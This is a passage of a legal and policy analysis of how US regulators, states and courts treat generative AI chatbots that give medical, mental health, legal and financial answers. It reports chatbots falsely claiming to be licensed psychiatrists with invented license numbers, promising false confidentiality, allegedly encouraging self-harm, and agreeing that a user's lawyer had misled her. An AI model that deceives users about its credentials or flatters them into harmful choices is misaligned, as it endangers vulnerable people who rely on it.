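On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The FDA said its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, was neither draft nor final guidance and did not address whether the agency had the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

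The paper's central idea is a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts. At the low end, it gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without directing the user to do anything. At the next level, it directs the user to act, for example by firmly recommending emergency care. Beyond that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the far end it acts alone. The other axis measures how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

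Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports several of the agency's examples of low and high risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust their insulin is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Severity also matters when the software acts alone, so prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

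Several details would cause problems for companies that present their chatbots' output as information. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. It would consider how a conversation was likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. It might place software for patients higher on the consequences axis, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Reviewers would count unnecessary trips to hospital as a harm, so a company could not make its chatbot look safe by having it tell every user to go.

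For testing, the FDA borrowed from the way doctors qualify. A company would first run its product through standard tests of skills such as recognizing an emergency and admitting uncertainty, then check it in more realistic settings, such as with trained actors playing patients. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors that trade, which would save its clients money before they have any revenue. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA had suggested similar trades before but had been reluctant to make them in practice, and that monitoring after sale might require new legal powers. After ephedra, a regulator has reason to be careful about relying on evidence gathered when people are already using a product.

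But the grid applies only to devices, and the paper does not explain which chatbot functions are devices. The FDA acknowledged that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in health care "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight". Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) called this a threshold issue critical to many developers.

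The omission matters more for ChatGPT Health than anything in the grid. A chatbot's answer about chest pain would rank as high risk if the company sold the chatbot for triage. But if another company offers the same answer as information and the FDA accepts that description, nobody places it on the grid. The FDA would assess the danger carefully only after the seller's stated purpose, or other evidence of intent, had made the product subject to regulation.

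### The comments

More than 500 people and organizations responded, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported in November that they included patients, health care providers and manufacturers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, wanted the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before considering its risk. It agreed that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive, but asked for objective criteria so that companies could tell how their products would be classified. The Chamber also objected to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It argued that a tool that prepares someone for their next appointment is quite different from one that tells them to change a medicine today. The distinction is fair, but the same chatbot can do both.

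The Chamber warned that when a small difference in how a company describes its product leads to a large difference in regulation, companies will design around that sharp boundary instead of reducing the risk. Supplement labels support this warning. But the Chamber also prefers to settle device status first, which would keep the sharpest boundary, between a regulated device and a product the FDA does not review.

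Provider groups were more concerned about who would be blamed. They asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would give up claims as the regulatory boundary, which would be hard for the FDA to do under a statute that defines a device by its intended use.

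The FDA says the responses will inform future guidance, which could take years. Covington noted that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed years later. Meanwhile, companies have reason to keep avoiding FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wanted to be "the guinea pig".

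### Whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI device

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced on June 25, 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. But after the August discussion paper, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled".

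FDA records help explain the contradiction. The agency cleared UpDoc's software on December 23, 2025, for prescription use by adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for adjusting them. The patient reports blood sugar readings and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product as a drug dose calculator.

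The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. It requires any later change to keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. The law firm Steptoe also separates conversation from dosing, describing a language model that handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm that sets the dose.

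UpDoc's cleared product can therefore contain a language model even if, as the government says, the FDA has not authorized a device whose medical function depends on generative AI. This is the most likely explanation, but the FDA has not confirmed it. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raised the possibility that the June announcement referred to a newer clearance that was not yet public, but Steptoe identified the clearance as the one from December.

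UpDoc's language model could still cause harm, for instance by recording a blood sugar of 215 as 250 and passing it to the dosing algorithm. The FDA accepted the product without a clinical study, relying on usability tests and software documentation. UpDoc had to supply that evidence because it sells the software for managing insulin. A patient can also ask a general chatbot how much insulin to take tonight, but the chatbot has no clinician's rules to follow and its maker has submitted nothing to the FDA.

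## Therapy and companion chatbots offered as wellness products

Unlike UpDoc's insulin software, most chatbots that people use for help with depression, anxiety or loneliness have no stated medical purpose. Their makers describe them as support, coaching, self-care or entertainment.

### How companies describe the chatbots and how people use them

Earkick, a mental health app, called its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" until 2025, when it switched to "chatbot for self care". Words such as "self care" fit the FDA's wellness policy more easily than "counselor" does. Earkick's co-founder told the Associated Press that September that users had called the chatbot a therapist first. The company had then adopted the word so that people searching for help would find the app. Replika sells a "companion who cares". Character.AI lets users create characters for other people to talk to, and presents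 the conversations as fiction.

In a study in *JMIR Mental Health* cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of people who use large language models said they had used one for mental health. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. More than 90% of those who had asked found the advice helpful, though that doesn't show that they got better. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

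The share is much smaller when measured by messages. Researchers working with OpenAI found in 2025 that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT. But even a small percentage can represent many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

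### What Woebot paid and what Character.AI paid

Woebot, a company founded by the psychologist Alison Darcy, tried to get its chatbot authorized as a medical product. The chatbot taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, mostly through replies that staff had written in advance. In 2021 the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which gets a company faster advice from the agency but does not permit it to sell the product. Woebot raised more than $100 million and reached about 1.5 million people, then closed its app on June 30, 2025. Darcy told STAT News that it closed mainly because meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization was expensive and difficult. She also said the agency had not worked out how to regulate the newer language models, which Woebot wanted to use.

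Authorization would not have guaranteed commercial success. Pear Therapeutics obtained it for three apps for treating addiction and insomnia, but went bankrupt in 2023 because too few insurers would pay for them.

General chatbots reached far more people without a clinical trial or an application to the FDA. Limbic, whose voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone, is instead in an FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorization, according to MedTech Dive.

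Character.AI later faced a series of lawsuits over harm to children, and it barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. On October 12, 2026, it filed for bankruptcy, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). A buyer called Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license and other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

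Whether they sought review does not fully explain why Woebot and Character.AI failed. Character.AI had also lost its founders to Google in 2024. But the timing of the costs matters to anyone starting a company. Woebot had to spend money before it could make a medical claim, whereas Character.AI grew for years before it faced the lawsuits.

### A product that makes its own claims

A chatbot writes new sentences for each user, some of which are claims about the chatbot itself, whereas a supplement bottle carries only the words its maker printed on it.

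In 2026 an investigator for Pennsylvania's licensing authority opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. Its profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied, "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had trained at Imperial College London. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was also licensed there and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by April 17, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

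The news site 404 Media reported in April 2025 that therapist characters on Instagram, which users had made with Meta's tools, claimed to be licensed and invented license numbers. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) describes tests by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI "therapist" promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The company's privacy policy allowed it to collect and use those conversations, and it later included them in what it put up for sale.

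Character.AI has displayed a disclaimer in its chats since before these tests, telling users that the character is not a real person and that they should treat what it says as fiction. The company added a stronger notice for characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names, telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. A supplement disclaimer accompanies a fixed claim, whereas these notices accompany a chatbot that generates new replies, including a yes when a user asks whether it is qualified. A worried user will probably give that answer more weight than the disclaimer.

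It is less clear who made the claim. A user wrote Emilie's profile, a language model produced the license number, and the company ran the service. The closest precedent is a small case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its website chatbot's wrong answer about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answer. But that chatbot gave information on the airline's behalf about the airline's own prices, whereas Emilie was a character created by a user, not the company.

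American device law has not settled whether a chatbot's own statements show what its maker intended the product to do. The FDA looks for the intent of the people legally responsible for a product, and a sentence nobody at the company wrote or read is weak evidence of that intent. The evidence is stronger once the company knows that its characters regularly make such statements and could stop them. The FDA could then treat the behavior as part of the product's design, much as it treated WHOOP's gauge.

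Chatbot claims are also harder to inspect than supplement labels. An official can buy one bottle and know what is printed on the rest of the batch, but another user might ask Emilie the same question and get a different answer. The investigator's questions were leading, which weakens the test as a measure of how often chatbots make such claims, though it is not unusual for a patient to ask whether a doctor is licensed.

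### State laws

Pennsylvania sued under its existing Medical Practice Act, which lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. Other states wrote new laws. Five laws from 2025 differ in what brings a chatbot within them:

| Law (2025) | What brings a chatbot under the law | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | The supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would think it could | Tell users it is AI; limits on advertising and on selling their data |
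| Nevada AB 406 | The provider says it offers professional mental health care, knowingly programs it to say so, or builds it specifically to provide such care | A ban, with penalties of up to $15,000 |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Someone offers therapy to the public, including by AI, without a licensed professional conducting it | A ban, with penalties of up to $10,000; limits on how therapists use AI |
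| California AB 489 | Its advertising or its functions imply that a licensed person is providing care | A ban, enforced by the licensing boards |
| California SB 243 | It can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations | Suicide-prevention measures; disclosure that it is AI; break reminders for minors |

Utah's law depends mostly on how a company markets its chatbot, although under the "reasonable person" test a company can't avoid the law just by staying silent. Nevada's law covers claims a chatbot makes itself, but only if the provider knowingly caused them, so a company could argue that it never programmed any character to claim a license. AB 489 fits Emilie's case better because it covers what the chatbot does as well as how the company advertises it.

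Illinois appears to have the strictest law, but even there a product's claims help determine whether the law covers it. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Ash, an app its maker had promoted as designed for therapy, stopped serving people in Illinois, but they could still ask ChatGPT about the same problems. The law may therefore have removed a product built for mental health while leaving a general-purpose chatbot available.

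SB 243 avoids this by regulating chatbots according to what they can do, so a company can't escape the law by calling a companion "entertainment". Its broad definition probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika, though it excludes customer service bots and some video game characters. The law also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the duties it imposes are modest. An operator must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, but it does not have to show in advance that the procedure works.

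States adopted both kinds of rule in 2026. Tennessee regulated claims by prohibiting companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. Washington passed a companion chatbot law that is closer to SB 243 but also limits techniques that keep minors talking. Much of the state activity that year concerned children, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

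Rules for minors would not cover many of the people in the lawsuits. Only two of the eight cases that first prompted California courts to group the claims against OpenAI involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

### Federal agencies and state attorneys general

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement, and how they develop characters. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders imposed no new limits on the products. The orders are useful because they seek internal records that outsiders would otherwise see only through a lawsuit.

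The FDA's digital health advisers met on November 6, 2025, to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency asked them to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then riskier versions, such as one sold without a prescription. All had a stated medical purpose. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Advisers and other experts also worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots. The FDA published the wider discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 and now plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. Neither the paper nor the guidance would by itself bring a chatbot sold as a companion under device law.

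State attorneys general have used consumer protection law, which does not require them to prove that a chatbot is a medical device. In August 2025, Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky is suing Character.AI and alleges that its chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

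On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They also object to its description of ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and failures to discourage suicide.

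A device case would depend on whether OpenAI's claims gave ChatGPT a medical purpose. The states only have to show that its safety claims misled people, so a company that avoids the word "therapy" can still lose because it promised that its product was safe.

OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the incidents in the suits may all have happened earlier. Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. No court has ruled on the states' claims.

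### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred her claims and that the app was not a product. On May 20, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026). She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it. She also said that at that stage she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

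A chatbot's false claim to be a therapist is hard to classify under that distinction, because the claim is expression but the decision not to filter it out is design. The parties settled before the court had to resolve this. Garcia's case ended on October 15, 2026, and the terms are not public. As of late October, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

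The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They claim defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the death, among other things, to misuse and "unintended use" of ChatGPT. It pointed to terms that barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. It also said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The family says the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his parents.

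"Unintended use" is a weaker defense in product liability law than in device law. California's Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a manufacturer can be liable when people use its product in a reasonably foreseeable way, even if it did not intend that use. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users are distressed, so it could hardly say that it did not foresee them. A seller also usually cannot use its terms to disclaim responsibility for injuries caused by a defective product. A good warning can defeat a claim that the company failed to warn, but it does not excuse a dangerous design if a safer one was practical.

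The product liability claims depend on ChatGPT being a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which require proof that OpenAI acted carelessly. The court combined *Raine* with eleven other cases in February 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still undecided.

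In another suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. His legal theory is closer to Pennsylvania's and does not depend on finding a design defect.

### The case for leaving chatbots available

More than 120 million Americans live in areas the government classifies as short of mental health professionals. Someone who is on a six-month waiting list or can't pay $150 an hour for therapy may have no alternative to a chatbot. Strict rules could also push people from apps designed with clinical advice toward general chatbots, as may have happened in Illinois.

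Some trials have found benefits. In 2017, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile randomly assigned 70 students to Woebot or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, but anxiety had not. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users, much more than among people on a waiting list.

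Those results are encouraging for Therabot, but they are weaker evidence about Character.AI or ChatGPT, because the Dartmouth team trained its chatbot on expert-written therapy conversations, and staff monitored users' messages and stepped in when necessary. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, since people who know they are getting no help may not improve much. In a trial by OpenAI and MIT researchers (2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

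The trials are a reason to test products of this kind, which premarket review is supposed to encourage. Woebot had trial evidence and still found the process too expensive, which is a good reason to make review cheaper. That a supervised companion worked is a much weaker reason to assume that an untested one does.

The free speech objection is strongest against laws that restrict what a chatbot may discuss. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to give speech less protection just because a professional was speaking. Illinois might have to explain why it can prohibit a supportive conversation with software but allow a self-help book with the same advice. A ban on falsely claiming a license is much easier to defend, since states have long been able to punish people who pretend to be doctors. Laws like AB 489 look safer in court than broad bans on AI therapy, although they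 leave most of what a chatbot says unregulated.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies have also asked Congress to replace state AI laws with one national standard, a step known as pre-emption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for a federal bill that would override them but spare child safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and six months later states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

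Congress considered several proposals to pre-empt state AI laws in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House offered the same month to support federal online safety and age verification laws in return for pre-emption. Free speech groups objected. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

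None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the state chatbot laws still apply. The wording of any final bill would determine whether they survive. A ban on state rules about "development" might not affect AB 489, because it concerns how a chatbot presents itself to patients. SB 243 would be more at risk if a court decided that its suicide-prevention measures dictated how companies build their models, unless Congress kept the child-safety exception and it was broad enough to cover a law that also protects adults.

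## Legal and financial answers: information or advice

The FDA could treat 23andMe's reports as medical devices without deciding whether they were information or advice. In law and finance, the outcome of a case often depends on that distinction. Anyone may publish general information about eviction or the stock market, but advice tailored to one person's circumstances may require a license. An unlicensed company therefore has a reason to call what it sells information.

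### Lowe's newsletters

Christopher Lowe's company was a registered investment adviser until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration. Lowe's convictions included misappropriating a client's money and stealing from a bank. He kept publishing newsletters, one of which told its 3,000 to 19,000 subscribers which stocks to buy, sell or hold. The SEC asked a court to stop him because he was selling investment advice without being registered.

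In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lowe, an investment newsletter publisher. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 exempts genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation". Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five justices that Congress had aimed the Act at "those who provide personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". A newsletter could recommend particular stocks under the exemption if it didn't tailor the advice to any reader's portfolio. But the exemption would not protect someone who promoted stocks for personal gain or sent out tips timed to market events.

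Stevens did not decide whether the First Amendment would have protected Lowe anyway. Justice Byron White and two colleagues thought it would. They believed the Act covered Lowe, but that Congress could not ban an unregistered person from publishing. White would have allowed licensing for anyone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and claims to exercise judgment for that client.

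Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial judge barred him from advising subscribers by phone, by individual letter or in person, and Lowe did not contest the hotline ban in the Supreme Court.

A chatbot is more like the hotline than the newsletter. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is 62, plans to retire in three years and has most of her savings in her employer's stock, then asks what to sell. The answer depends on her facts and goes only to her, so it has no general circulation, however many other people use the same chatbot. The publishers' exemption therefore looks like a poor defense for a personal answer. The company could still argue that it isn't in the business of advising on securities, or that a user has no relationship of trust with software, and *Lowe* doesn't settle either point.

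### Quicken Family Lawyer

Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and helped them fill in wills and other legal documents. A Texas committee that polices the unlicensed practice of law sued the company. In January 1999 a federal judge, Barefoot Sanders, ruled for the committee and banned the program from the state.

Sanders thought the software did more than a book of blank forms. In passages quoted by Truth on the Market's *Lawyers vs. software* (2011), he wrote that it "purports to select" the right document, "customizes the documents" and creates "an air of reliability". The software had a disclaimer, but according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, it was not on the packaging and users saw it only when they first started the program.

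The legislature was already considering an exemption for self-help legal products. Supporters argued that many people could not afford lawyers and that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about these products, according to the House Research Organization's *HB 1507* (1999). Opponents objected to "cyber lawyers", on-screen figures that asked about a user's situation and gave a legal opinion. Other critics thought the proposed warning was too weak, because a seller could print it on the box and still advertise the product as a replacement for a lawyer.

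In 1999, Texas amended its law so that selling software is not the practice of law if the product states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. Because of this change, the Fifth Circuit lifted a ban on the sale of Parsons Technology's legal software that June (*Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc*, 1999).

In Texas, a conspicuous disclaimer takes software outside the definition of law practice. Disclaimers have less legal effect for supplements and wellness devices. A supplement maker's disclaimer does not make a disease claim lawful, and the FDA could discount WHOOP's because of how the product worked. A chatbot that displayed a disclaimer prominently would have a good claim to the Texas exemption, though a sentence in the terms of use probably would not be conspicuous enough.

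The exemption applies only in Texas, and other states define the practice of law differently. Precedents on legal software are also scarce. In *Can software practice law* (2011), Fortune expected a Missouri case brought by customers of the document service LegalZoom to produce only the second court ruling on the subject.

### One eviction, three answers

Suppose a tenant is behind on her rent in a state where a landlord must give five days' written notice before suing. She asks a chatbot how eviction works, and it explains the notice period, the hearing and the usual defenses. She could find the same information in a library book, which anyone can publish without a license.

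She then adds that the notice arrived on March 3 and that the landlord sued on March 6. The chatbot tells her that the landlord sued too soon and that she probably has a defense. It has only applied the rule to two dates, which she could have done herself. But she may now rely on a conclusion about her own case, and that conclusion could be wrong because she left out something a lawyer would have asked about, such as an earlier notice.

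Finally, she asks for something to give the court, and the chatbot writes a motion to dismiss with her name, the case number and both dates. Sanders would presumably have called this practicing law, since the chatbot selects and customizes the document far more thoroughly than Quicken did. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition covers the preparation of court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters, so in Illinois the answer about her dates might also count as practicing law. In Texas, a clear notice might protect even the draft motion.

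The tenant can lawfully file the motion, because people may represent themselves. It is harder to decide whether the chatbot's maker has practiced law. Parsons chose which forms to put in its program, whereas the AI company did not separately decide to offer eviction motions.

### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" rather than as information. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving customers. According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether its legal documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired or retained attorneys to check them. The FTC also challenged a claim that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address.

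DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported. The FTC finalized its order in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It also may not claim that its service can replace a professional unless it has evidence.

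These terms restrict what DoNotPay can claim but not which documents it can draft. The case is a warning to companies that exaggerate, but it gives the FTC little help against a company that drafts the same documents and describes its service modestly.

### OpenAI's rule on tailored advice

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, prohibit using its services to give "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitable professional takes part. Rumors spread that ChatGPT would no longer answer legal or medical questions. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* rejected a similar claim about financial advice.

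OpenAI said the model's behavior had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. The update had combined the rules for its different products. After the update, FindLaw asked ChatGPT for a contract between a writer and an agent. ChatGPT produced one and recommended consulting a legal professional.

The restriction was not new. A developer building a medical app had quoted an earlier version in *API usage policy*, a post on OpenAI's forum. That version required professional review of "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice". The 2025 wording no longer mentions finance, but it still covers any advice that requires a license.

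A commentator quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* thought OpenAI wanted to shift responsibility to its users. The rule may shift responsibility to a business that sells ChatGPT's advice to customers, but it is less clear whether a tenant who asks about her own eviction is "providing" advice to anyone. The rule also has an obvious weakness as a defense for OpenAI, since ChatGPT readily writes things that the rule appears to forbid.

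### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits with the insurer Nippon Life and gave up her right to sue over it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer explained why she couldn't. She then allegedly uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". Nippon alleges, according to Kalish (2026) in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, that ChatGPT agreed with her, and that she fired her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 court filings, including one with an invented citation.

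Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, accusing it of practicing law without a license, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process (Nippon Life, 2026). The insurer wants $300,000 plus another $10 million, according to *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* (So, 2026).

In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill and isn't a person, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI also called ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice", and said users had agreed not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice.

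Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for arguing both that ChatGPT improves access to justice and that it knows no law. The two claims can both be true, as they are of a law book. But unlike a law book, ChatGPT can read a woman's letters from her lawyer and agree that he has misled her. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes.

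Nippon Life also alleged that OpenAI's terms did not prohibit using ChatGPT for legal advice until October 2025. The developer's forum post casts doubt on this, unless the earlier rule applied only to people building products with OpenAI's models. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* considers whether a court might treat the policy change as an admission or as a defense. If OpenAI already had such a rule, the change matters less to either side.

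The case may not settle whether a chatbot can practice law, because a judge could dismiss the licensing claim on either of two grounds without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers were legal advice. First, Nippon relied on an Illinois statute from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed "persons" from practice, rather than a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit. Second, licensing laws mainly protect the person who receives the advice, and Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent. As of October 9, 2026, the case was pending and both sides had filed their arguments on dismissal.

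Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that OpenAI made a design mistake. It says that disclaimers don't separate information from advice, and that a company should build its system to refuse requests that cross the boundary. Such refusals might have stopped Dela Torre's filings, but they might also leave the tenant with a general account of eviction law and no warning that her landlord had sued too early.

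### New York's liability bill

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would let people sue over a chatbot's professional advice. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, told Reuters that no law stops a language model from saying it is a lawyer and giving legal advice, according to Law Commentary's *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots From Giving Legal*. The official summary describes the bill as covering chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals.

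The main provision is much broader. PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor threatening AI providers* quotes it as prohibiting "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if a person gave it. The crimes it refers to include practicing law, medicine, psychology and several other professions without a license. A chatbot could therefore break the rule without claiming to be a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends.

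The general explanation given to the tenant should be safe, since a person may publish one without a license. The drafted motion probably would not be safe, and a court would have to decide whether the answer that used her dates was. Under the bill described in Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the chatbot's operator couldn't escape liability by disclosing that the chatbot isn't human. The bill excludes companies that only license the underlying technology to others, so if a housing charity ran its own chatbot on a licensed model, the charity might be liable and the model's developer might not.

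The bill stalled in the Senate Rules Committee in June 2025, according to Open States' *S 7263* (2025). It passed another committee 6–0 in early 2026, StateScoop reported. But by July the amended version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), was back in Rules and had not passed the Senate. Dechert reported that a similar bill in Virginia also failed to get out of committee. New Hampshire was considering a bill that would ban AI from providing licensed services but would not let users sue.

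### Who benefits from a loose rule

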